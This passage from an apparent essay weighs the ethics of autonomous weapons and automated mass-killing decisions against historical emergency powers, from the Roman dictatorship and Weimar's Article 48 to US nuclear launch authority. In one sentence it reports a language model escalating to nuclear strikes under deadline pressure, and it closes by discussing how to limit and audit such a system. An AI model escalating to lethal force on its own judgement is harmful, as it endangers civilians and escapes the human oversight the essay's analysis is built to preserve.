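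Mines fit the argument better, because nobody decides when a mine goes off. Heyns counts this among the reasons for the ban on landmines. However, the 1997 treaty bans only mines designed to be set off by people. It does not cover mines meant for tanks and ships, which also kill without a human decision. The states that signed the treaty therefore seem to have cared more about protecting civilians such as farmers than about whether a human decides to kill.

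A soldier who shoots an enemy while thinking about something else is able to grasp what he is doing, but doesn't. If only the capacity matters, it is hard to see how it benefited the man he shot. If he has to use it, a large share of the killing in any war wrongs its victims. Asaro partly accepts this. He says that a badly trained person who approves targets from a list, with no time to think, may be no better than an automaton, and that it is unethical to design a system that way. He also says that people's failure to meet a standard is no reason to lower it. That is a fair reply, but it turns the argument into an objection to thoughtless killing by anyone, which may also apply to a president with four minutes to decide.

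Other critics have questioned the concept of dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, and she advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. *Is there a right to use military force below the threshold*, an article in a German journal of military ethics, calls the dignity argument "perhaps more rhetorical than substantial" because there is no agreed definition of dignity that would support it.

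I think one argument against delegation survives these objections, though it supports something narrower than a ban in principle. An enemy soldier can throw down his rifle and hope that the person aiming at him will spare him. Heyns stresses that people sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, while a machine built to meet the legal minimum never will. Losing that chance of mercy matters on a battlefield. The residents in the city case would lose less, since they would never face a president in person either, though she might still hesitate for their sake.

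### Who would answer for the deaths

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns from its surroundings, its makers cannot fully predict what it will do, so it may seem unfair to hold them, or anyone else, responsible for the result.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies this to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, knowing they want to surrender, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because relatives deserve to know who killed their son and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held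 responsible for the deaths it causes.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, set out why he rejects each candidate:

- **The programmer** built a system that learns and acts in ways nobody scripted, so its choices are outside her control.
- **The commander** sent it out, but a commander is not normally to blame when a subordinate departs from orders.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so punishing it is pointless. If it ever could suffer, its own life would matter, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

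Under existing law, no one may be held responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. According to the UN Human Rights Council report, commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it beforehand and did nothing, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. It is unclear how much a commander "should have known" about software she cannot read. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but many would have to do so in a foreign country and could not afford it.

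Several philosophers think Sparrow gives up too early on finding someone responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in responsibility comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by institutions, which have been putting distance between soldiers and their victims since long-range artillery. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One argument against that claim is that if the machine in Sparrow's story really makes a decision, it ought to be responsible, and if it doesn't, the decision belongs to the people behind it.

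Simpson and Müller compare lethal machines to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for whom he shoots, but the warlord who armed him is responsible, because he gave a weapon to someone who lacked the competence to use it. In the same way, a general is responsible when he deploys a machine that isn't up to the job.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person sign a "blank check", accepting blame in advance for whatever the machine does. In the city case, the prime minister might sign a statement on the day the system goes live. This would at least give her a strong reason to read the test results first. But she could accept blame without deserving it. If she did everything right and the system still failed, punishing her would mostly give the public someone to be angry with.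 A badly designed scheme could also shift the blame to a junior operator.

Heyns suggested more modest measures that are not technically difficult, including assigning responsibility before deployment, recording everything the machine does, and reviewing every lethal use afterwards.

The responsibility gap is smaller in the city case than in Sparrow's aircraft case. The officials who approved the 90% threshold knew that some alarms would be false, so when a false alarm leads the system to kill a million people, they cannot claim that its action was unforeseeable. They could make that claim more plausibly if the system were built around a language model, which is a reason not to build it that way.

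### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, and argue that this can be permissible. They compare the weapons to a well-built bridge that collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years. Making every bridge strong enough for that flood would use money that could save more lives elsewhere, so the deaths from the collapse are tragic but nobody's fault. They use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that engineers must achieve.

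They argue that autonomous weapons are permissible only if an army that includes them exposes civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human army would. The risk from such an army must also be as low as technology allows.

This differs from simply counting lives, though it sounds similar. In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among several policies.

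| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it does so by making one million people five times less safe than if the government had done nothing. Those people could reasonably object. Under G, some people gain more than others, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G by keeping one side's soldiers out of danger and making the other side's civilians somewhat safer than they would be if human soldiers fought.

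Their argument depends on the assumption that the war would happen anyway. If having such weapons makes a government more willing to fight, the civilians should compare r₂ with the risk they would have faced in peace.

It also gives little support to the city system. Tolerance excuses a machine that aims at legitimate targets and occasionally malfunctions, but the city system kills innocent people even when it works perfectly. Once the alarm sounds, the city's residents are like the unlucky million under F, except that they face certain death instead of a small risk. Even if citizens who did not know where they lived would have accepted the system, a person who agreed to a small risk has not obviously agreed to let the state kill her if she turns out to live in the affected city.

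### Machines without fear or revenge

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for machines that kill. He argues that soldiers do much of their wrong because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. As Heyns reported to the UN Human Rights Council, a robot would not act out of panic or revenge, and it would not rape or torture anyone unless programmed to. A soldier who sees an unknown man in a doorway may also shoot to save his own life, while a robot could wait, move closer and fire only if the man fired at it.

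Arkin proposed adding an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders and blocks any that break them. If machines with this software obeyed the law better than soldiers do, armies might even have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups have wanted armies to use precise bombs where they have them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) adds that fewer young people would carry the guilt of killing. Heyns regards that burden as a restraint on war, so lifting it also counts against using the machines.

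Asaro replied that most of these benefits are possible without handing the decision to a machine. A soldier who operates a drone from far away does not fear for his life, and software that spots civilians better than he does could warn him. This seems right where there is time for a warning. A governor that could veto a human's attack would also keep the benefit, although Arkin's point would apply again if the soldier overrode the veto in anger.

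Some machines may now share these weaknesses. A fixed program doesn't panic, but language models learn from what people have written. A model like GPT-5.2, which turned to nuclear strikes as its deadlines approached, could therefore decide as a frightened person would without feeling anything.

Whether r₂ is lower than r₁ is a factual question, but answering it would take a lot of data. Suppose soldiers unlawfully kill someone in 1 engagement in 100 and machines do so in 1 in 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 engagements by each. The two sets of engagements would have to be similar, since an army would probably give machines the easier tasks at first. Someone other than the army or the manufacturer would have to judge which killings were unlawful. The enemy would also need to have had time to learn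 how to fool the machines.

Even a good result of this kind would not establish the total number of deaths. If machines halved unlawful deaths per operation and governments then launched three times as many operations, unlawful deaths would rise by 50%.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) took the case for autonomous targeting seriously in specific settings, but still defended the intuition that something is wrong with it. A submarine hunting other submarines is a plausible setting, because there are hardly any civilians to mistake for the enemy. A system that has to decide once in a century whether to destroy a city could not, and should not, build up a comparable record of 4,700 engagements.

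### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

On 5 January 2003, an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled the banking district of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting what he asked for.

This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass an Aviation Security Act in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Fighters first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn it and turn it away. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the government, could give the order.

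Six people who often travelled by air challenged the law, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the section void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court reasoned from the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the German constitution, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. It held that passengers on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and a state that shoots down the plane to save others does the same, because it decides on its own that they will die.

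The judges then dealt with the replies one by one:

- Passengers do not accept the risk of a shoot-down by boarding. The court called this idea an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that they may have only minutes to live, since a short life has the same protection as a long one. In any case, nobody on the ground can be sure that they are doomed.
- Being trapped inside a weapon does not make them part of it.
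- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only means that the constitution allows.

The court also gave weight to uncertainty. Associations of pilots and cabin crew had told it that fighter pilots could see little of what was happening aboard, and that the minister would usually have to act on suspicion. But the judges did not rest the ruling on this alone, and would have struck down the law even if better information had been available.

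The court saw no such problem with shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers aboard. Attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. The court struck down this part of the provision too, because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it. In 2012 the court relaxed its view of when the armed forces may use military weapons at home, but it left its reasoning about dignity in place.

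The court did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. It also left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy society and its legal order, since the Act dealt with accidents and crimes on a smaller scale. The court noted that the case concerned force used outside a state of war.

If the German parliament passed a law for the city case, it would probably be struck down too. The residents are innocent and cannot leave. Some may be carrying the pathogen without knowing it, but that doesn't make them part of a weapon, just as boarding a hijacked plane doesn't make the passengers part of one. The residents' position is worse in one respect, because a minister who shoots down an airliner wants to stop the aircraft and would be glad if everyone aboard survived, while the plan for the city works only if the residents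 die.

Supporters of the city system would point to the question the court left open. A group that released a pathogen to end civilisation might be attacking society itself, while a laboratory accident that killed as many people would not be such an attack. The legal answer could therefore depend on intent, which a sensor for microbes cannot detect.

Section 14(3) gave the decision to a minister and was still void, so the ruling was not about machines. Anyone who opposes the city system because the state must not treat people as objects has to oppose a president's order to destroy the city for the same reason.

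In practice, though, it affects automation differently. The court forbade the legislature to authorise such killings in advance, but did not settle how to treat a person who acts without authority and then faces trial. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would order a shoot-down regardless in an extreme emergency. A minister can break the law in an emergency and ask a court to excuse it afterwards. Software can destroy a city only if somebody has specified beforehand that it should, and the court ruled out that kind of advance authorisation.

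### Counting lives instead

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would find the ruling very hard to accept. Suppose 200 people are aboard the airliner and 3,000 are in the building, everyone aboard survives if the hijackers miss, and the wreckage hurts nobody. By the earlier rule for when to act, shooting saves lives overall if the chance that the hijackers will hit the building is above 200 ÷ 3,200, or about 6%. The court would forbid shooting even if they were certain to hit it, when the passengers would die either way and shooting would save the 3,000 people inside. In terms of the earlier weight w, the court treats killing as so much worse than failing to save that no number of lives can outweigh it, at least outside the cases it left open.

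Consequentialists have no objection to machines as such, but that doesn't mean they should want the city system. They would look at how often it was wrong, who might misuse it, and what people would do if they knew it was there. Residents who expected the state to kill them after an alarm would flee at the first rumour of an outbreak and carry the infection with them. A consequentialist could reasonably support an absolute legal ban because governments that allow exceptions will allow bad ones.

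But that support is conditional, and someone who believes the court's principle would want it to be unconditional. Most people seem to hold some of each view. They would divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but they would be horrified by a government that kept a list of cities it was prepared to burn. For them, much depends on how many lives would be saved and lost. In the city case those numbers are guesses, and it seems wrong to give up a basic protection on the basis of guesses.

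### What the public thinks

People tend to dislike machines making moral decisions. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of this aversion in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), covering driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants preferred a human to decide, largely because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but removing it entirely was difficult.

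Their explanation is close to the dignity argument's second premise. A later experiment suggests that, with weapons, the public worries more about mistakes than about dignity. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked a large sample of Americans about autonomous weapons. Support depended heavily on whether participants believed the weapons were more prone to error than ones under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition. If that is right, much of the opposition could fade as the weapons made fewer mistakes.

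Surveys cannot show whether delegating killing to a machine is wrong. They have some legal relevance, because a long-standing clause in the laws of war refers to the "dictates of public conscience", but public opinion shifts with the reported error rate, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent ban.

In 2025 the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett published four studies of moral advice with about 2,600 participants. People trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they trusted both less when the advice was to sacrifice some people for the greater good. They also expected AI to give such advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. The city system would have to make this kind of sacrifice, so many of the people it saved might never trust it again.

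## Precedents for giving one person emergency power

States have often given one person exceptional power because they thought a danger would not wait for ordinary procedure. Whoever designs such a power has the same problem as the designers of the city system: how to let someone act quickly without losing control of them. Five questions make the solutions easier to compare:

1. Who declares the emergency?
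2. Who wields the power?
3. How long does it last?
4. What does it exclude?
5. Who reviews its use afterwards?

### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally shared the highest office of the Roman Republic for a year, and each could block the other. In an emergency, one of them named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The consul did not normally name himself, so declaring an emergency meant giving power to someone else.

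A Roman dictator was appointed for a stated task, often to fight a war, but sometimes only to hold elections or, in a few cases, to hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall. He was supposed to resign when he had finished, and within six months at most. According to ancient writers, he needed the Senate's approval to spend money and by custom did not command armies outside Italy. In the most famous story, which is probably part legend, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped Roman army, and gave up the dictatorship on the sixteenth day.

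The procedure could fail if nobody could reach a consul. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene in 217 BC, one consul was dead and the other was cut off from the city. According to the historian Livy, an assembly therefore elected Fabius Maximus dictator instead.

It is less clear who could review a dictator's conduct. Some ancient writers thought nobody could call him to account. But Livy describes a dictator, Gaius Maenius, who resigned in 314 BC to answer a charge in court and was acquitted.

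The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. When the office returned 120 years later, it shared little with the old one but its name. In 82 BC, after the general Sulla had won a civil war, his army controlled Rome and both consuls were dead. A temporary official put through a law that made Sulla dictator with no time limit, to write laws and reorganise the state. Sulla published lists of his enemies, whom anyone could kill for a reward. He later resigned voluntarily.

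Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted 11 days, and he used it mainly to hold elections. He later received the office for a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony soon had the dictatorship abolished.

Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships worked for about three centuries, while no dictator had an army that would back him against the Senate. Sulla and Caesar each had such an army, and could ignore the limit if they chose.

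### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president take whatever measures he needed to restore public order when it was in serious danger. Under Article 48 he could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. The chancellor or another minister had to countersign his orders. The president also had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, which could cancel any measure by majority vote. Article 48 set no time limit on these measures. The constitution left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

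Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, against uprisings and for economic measures. It became a normal way of governing in 1930. That July, the Reichstag rejected a package of taxes and spending cuts from the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

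The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932. Over the same three years, emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then to about 60. The Reichstag could still cancel them, but the Social Democrats, the largest party until July 1932, tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared that whoever replaced him would be worse.

In July 1932 another chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. A court ruled in October that he had partly exceeded his powers, but his appointees kept running Prussia.

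Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven rights until further notice. The police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. In March, with the Communist members in custody or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. Unlike the decree, the act was set to expire after four years. A Reichstag of Nazis and their allies renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

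Article 48 of the Weimar constitution had a serious flaw, because the president could dissolve the parliament that was supposed to review his decrees. It was only one cause of the collapse of German democracy, since mass unemployment and the lack of a workable parliamentary majority would have strained any constitution.

### The American president and the bomb

The president's sole power to order a nuclear attack began as a restraint. According to Knight-Boyle, Harry Truman had little to do with ordering the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the written order of July 1945, which told the air force to keep dropping bombs as they became ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

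On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic weapons, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council made presidential control of their use formal policy.

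The rule was meant to make nuclear use harder, but its justification changed once the Soviet Union could attack the United States with little warning. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* attributes the present emphasis on speed to that threat, and the rule now helps make nuclear use fast. Presidents also refused to let allies slow them down. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt had agreed with Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. Truman told a later prime minister only that he hoped to keep him informed, and guidelines agreed with NATO in 1962 promised consultation "if time permits".

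The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes nuclear launch orders that a US president gives after the military alerts him to an attack reported by sensors from those he initiates himself. The procedure is much the same in both cases. An officer who stays near the president carries a briefcase, called the "football", containing communications equipment and a book of prepared attack plans. The president picks a plan, or asks for a new one if there is time, and proves his identity by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then sends the forces a coded message about 150 characters long. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own locked safes.

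These checks establish who gave the order, but not whether he is sober, well advised or right. The card is also an imperfect proof of identity because it can be lost. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI found it in the rubbish.

American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and a nuclear strike has to satisfy the laws of war like any other attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. It expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, officers would first ask what was going on. They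 would have time to do this if no missiles were on the way.

During a war, however, there is little protection against a president who becomes erratic, according to Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Pentagon's Joint Staff. He also said that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million Americans. The reasoning behind the city case is similar, except that Weaver would expect someone to convince a lawyer that the strike would save those people.

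The crews who launch the missiles have almost no basis for refusing. They don't know why the order came, and they are entitled to presume it is lawful. The launch procedure also makes individual refusals nearly irrelevant. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them, so at least four crews would have to refuse to prevent a launch. If each officer had an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one officer's refusal stopped that crew, the chance of four or more crews refusing would be about 1 in 2,400.

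Senior officials have sometimes tried to add their own check on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told the officers involved in nuclear command to call him if they received such an order. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" and not in the chain of command. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch. An official who can block a president on his own judgement has also taken an emergency power that nobody gave him, though many people may be glad that Schlesinger and Milley tried.

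**Requiring a second approval.** In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that earlier reforms aimed to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. The main ones are:

- **Congress.** A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require the approval of Congress before a nuclear first strike. The Congressional Research Service traces versions of it back to September 2016. Markey's proposed amendment in the U.S. Senate (2025) would make it national policy that no first strike should take place unless Congress has declared war.
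- **The defense secretary.** U.S. Congress' *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Representative Scott Peters, would bar spending on a first strike unless the secretary had certified to congressional leaders, within the previous seven days, that the president's decision was valid and legal.
- **Two cabinet members.** Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2017 that the defense secretary should certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

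The Peters bill treats a launch on warning as a first strike, since no enemy weapon has exploded, but exempts it from certification, along with strikes during a declared war. The exemptions are understandable, because getting a second signature might take longer than the missiles take to arrive. But they mean that the bill would restrain a reckless president only when there is no declared war or warning of an attack. It would do nothing to prevent a launch based on a false alarm, which is the danger most relevant to automation.

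Knight-Boyle doubts that requiring a second official would help much. The president appoints the defense secretary, and could presumably dismiss one who refused to sign. If the second official were dead or out of reach, the country might be unable to respond. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. Her conclusion seems too pessimistic for first strikes outside a war, when there would be time to find a substitute for a missing official.

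### Permission given in advance

Officers saw early that an enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing the president. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, secretly arranged in 1950 to take control of the bombs if an attack cut him off from Washington.

Dwight Eisenhower preferred to delegate this power through written rules. In April 1956 he gave air-defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions. According to National Security Archive documents, these let certain top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, respond to some attacks with nuclear weapons if nobody could reach the president. Such attacks included a Soviet missile launch against the United States and a sudden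 Soviet attack on major American forces in Europe.

Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much freedom and was closely involved in drafting their instructions. The National Security Archive concludes that presidents accepted almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Commanders could act if the president could not be reached, a condition that was meant for a catastrophe but could also be met by bad radio reception. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960, wrote that the commander there regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and had passed his authority on to officers below him who regularly lost contact with him.

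In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left in place the instructions that made this possible. A related set of orders, code-named Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if China had nothing to do with the attack. Lyndon Johnson changed these orders in October 1968, after his advisers at a meeting unanimously recommended it. Commanders were no longer to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

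Later presidents gradually withdrew predelegated authority as warning systems and communications improved, though NORAD's commander apparently kept some of it until 1992. The equipment changed more slowly than the policy, and Knight-Boyle notes that submarine crews could still technically launch without outside codes until 1997.

The public learned most of this very late. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced the first official confirmation, almost 40 years after Eisenhower had approved the instructions. The White House would not comment, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited other sources who said that some elements still existed. The government did not declassify the instructions themselves until April 2001 (National Security Archive,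 2001). Such an arrangement could ensure retaliation, but because it was secret, it did little to deter anyone. The same was true of the Soviet Perimeter system.

Britain also prepares for the death of its leader. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. He reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the main options for the letter's instructions as retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, or joining an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

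These letters of last resort are the closest human equivalent to the rule in the city case. One person decides in advance whether to order mass killing, without knowing the circumstances, and may be dead when somebody acts on the decision. But a prime minister can leave the decision to the commander, who will at least know what has happened since. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have retaliated if he had judged it necessary, and that he could never have forgiven himself. Because nobody else knows what a letter says, a prime minister can order restraint without weakening deterrence. If a program had to pass inspection, the inspectors would learn whether it was set to retaliate.

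### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the American government tried to give this kind of authority within minutes. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed what happened in its 2004 report.

Between about 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a bunker under the White House, heard that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington and authorised fighters to shoot it down. The aircraft, United 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers, but the bunker was receiving projections of its path rather than radar sightings.

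Cheney said President George W. Bush had approved the policy in an earlier telephone call. The Commission found no documentary record of that call, but Bush had confirmed the authorisation by 10:20. The order reached the regional air-defence headquarters at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it on to the fighter pilots over Washington, because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. At 10:39 Cheney told the defense secretary that he believed the fighters had already shot down a couple of aircraft. The fighters had not fired, and their pilots did not know they had permission to.

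Meanwhile, other fighters took off from a base near Washington. Their permission to fire had come through the Secret Service, outside the normal chain of command. Some of the jets had no missiles, and their pilots were prepared to ram an airliner.

A faster system could have delivered the order to every pilot at once. But at about 10:30 people in the bunker received a report of another hijacked aircraft, only a few miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot. The aircraft was a medical helicopter. Confusion over the order may have saved its crew, though it would also have let a real attacker through.

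### The answers compared

| Precedent | Who declares | Who wields | How long | What it excludes | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman dictatorship | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice | The man he names | Until the task is done, six months at most | By custom, matters outside the task and commands outside Italy | Perhaps a court, after he resigns |
| Sulla and Caesar | In effect, the general whose army holds Rome | The same general | As long as he likes | Almost nothing | Nobody while he holds power |
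| Article 48 | The president, with a minister's signature | The president and cabinet | No fixed limit | Suspension of rights other than the seven listed | Courts, and a Reichstag that the president can dissolve |
| American nuclear launch | The president | The president | Permanently available | Unlawful orders | Congress, courts and voters, if they survive |
| Eisenhower's predelegation | A commander who thinks the conditions hold | The same commander | Until a president withdraws it | Cases outside the written conditions | In practice, historians decades later |
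| Letters of last resort | A submarine commander | The commander, following the letter | Until the prime minister leaves office | Whatever the letter rules out | Perhaps nobody |
| 11 September | The vice president, citing the president | Fighter pilots | That day | Aircraft that are not a threat | The 9/11 Commission |

Only the early Roman system reliably separated the person who decided there was an emergency from the person who received emergency power. In most of the other systems, whoever decides also gains power or already controls the weapons. This is partly because decisions must now be made faster, since a commander who sees bombers on radar has minutes to act, while a consul had days to choose a dictator.

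### Can rules bind an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought legal limits on emergency power were partly an illusion. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that a law can describe normal situations, but nobody can list in advance every danger to the state or everything the state might have to do about it. Someone therefore has to decide when the normal rules no longer apply and what to do instead, and no rule can fully control that decision. Schmitt defended Papen's takeover of Prussia in court in 1932 and joined the Nazi party the next year.

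Schmitt's politics do not refute his argument, which has some merit. If he is right, an automated system cannot handle true emergencies, because it can only apply criteria that somebody has already written or trained into it. The real emergency power would belong to the person who switches it on or overrides it. But Schmitt infers too quickly that if rules cannot cover every emergency in advance, they cannot bind anyone during one. A constitution can forbid torture without predicting the crisis in which someone will want to use it. It can also set who decides and for how long, as Rome's did, without specifying the danger.

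The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted that democracies sometimes need emergency powers. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he studied Rome, Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and drew up 11 conditions for using such powers. Among them, the emergency must make the power necessary, and the person who will hold it must not decide whether to create it or when to end it. The law must also provide for its end from the start, and its holder must answer afterwards for what he did. Weimar's emergency powers fail several of these conditions, as does the US president's power to launch nuclear weapons, which requires no declared emergency and has no end date.

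In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor, proposed a way to make the expiry of emergency powers harder to evade. After a terrorist attack, the president could declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or two that Congress might need to meet. A simple majority could then extend it for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. In a legislature of 100 members, it would at first take 50 to block an extension, but eventually only 21. A president with a loyal majority could therefore not prolong the emergency forever, as long as enough opponents remained free to vote. The rule would not have saved the Reichstag in March 1933, because the arrests had begun before it met.

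### Putting the questions to a machine

In the city case, the software both declares the emergency and acts on it, which breaks Rossiter's rule. A legislature could partly separate these roles by keeping the system off until it voted to switch it on. But if the alarm is the first sign of danger, there is no time for a vote. The legislators would have to switch the system on before anything had happened, which might create a standing power like the president's.

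Expiry is easy to build into an automated system. The system could require a new code every 30 days, with each part of the code held by a different institution, and shut down if any of them withheld its part. Unlike Caesar, a simple program has no ambition to stay in office. But the people who benefit from the program may want to stay in power, and the Enabling Act shows that an expiry date offers little protection if they control the renewal.

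Switching the system on only in a crisis also reduces the risk of false alarms less than one might expect. Take the earlier false-alarm rates of 1 in 10,000 on a normal day and 1 in 1,000 on a crisis day, and suppose a crisis lasts 30 days a year. A system that is always on has a yearly chance of at least one false alarm of

1 − 0.9999^335 × 0.999^30 ≈ 6.2%.

For a system that is on only during the crisis, the chance is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. Running the system for a twelfth of the time removes only about half the risk.

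Engineers can limit an automated system's scope more firmly than Article 48 limited the president's. Hindenburg could go further than before just by signing a decree, while a program connected only to road barriers and train signals cannot send bombers. But officials would be tempted to add a new connection during a crisis, when the legislature was least able to object.

An automated system's logs could also be better than human records. The 9/11 Commission had to reconstruct a shoot-down order from notes and memories, and never found a record of the call that supposedly authorized it. The system could send a copy of every reading and order to several independent bodies in real time. Someone would still have to be allowed to read the copies, however, and Eisenhower's instructions were kept secret for decades.

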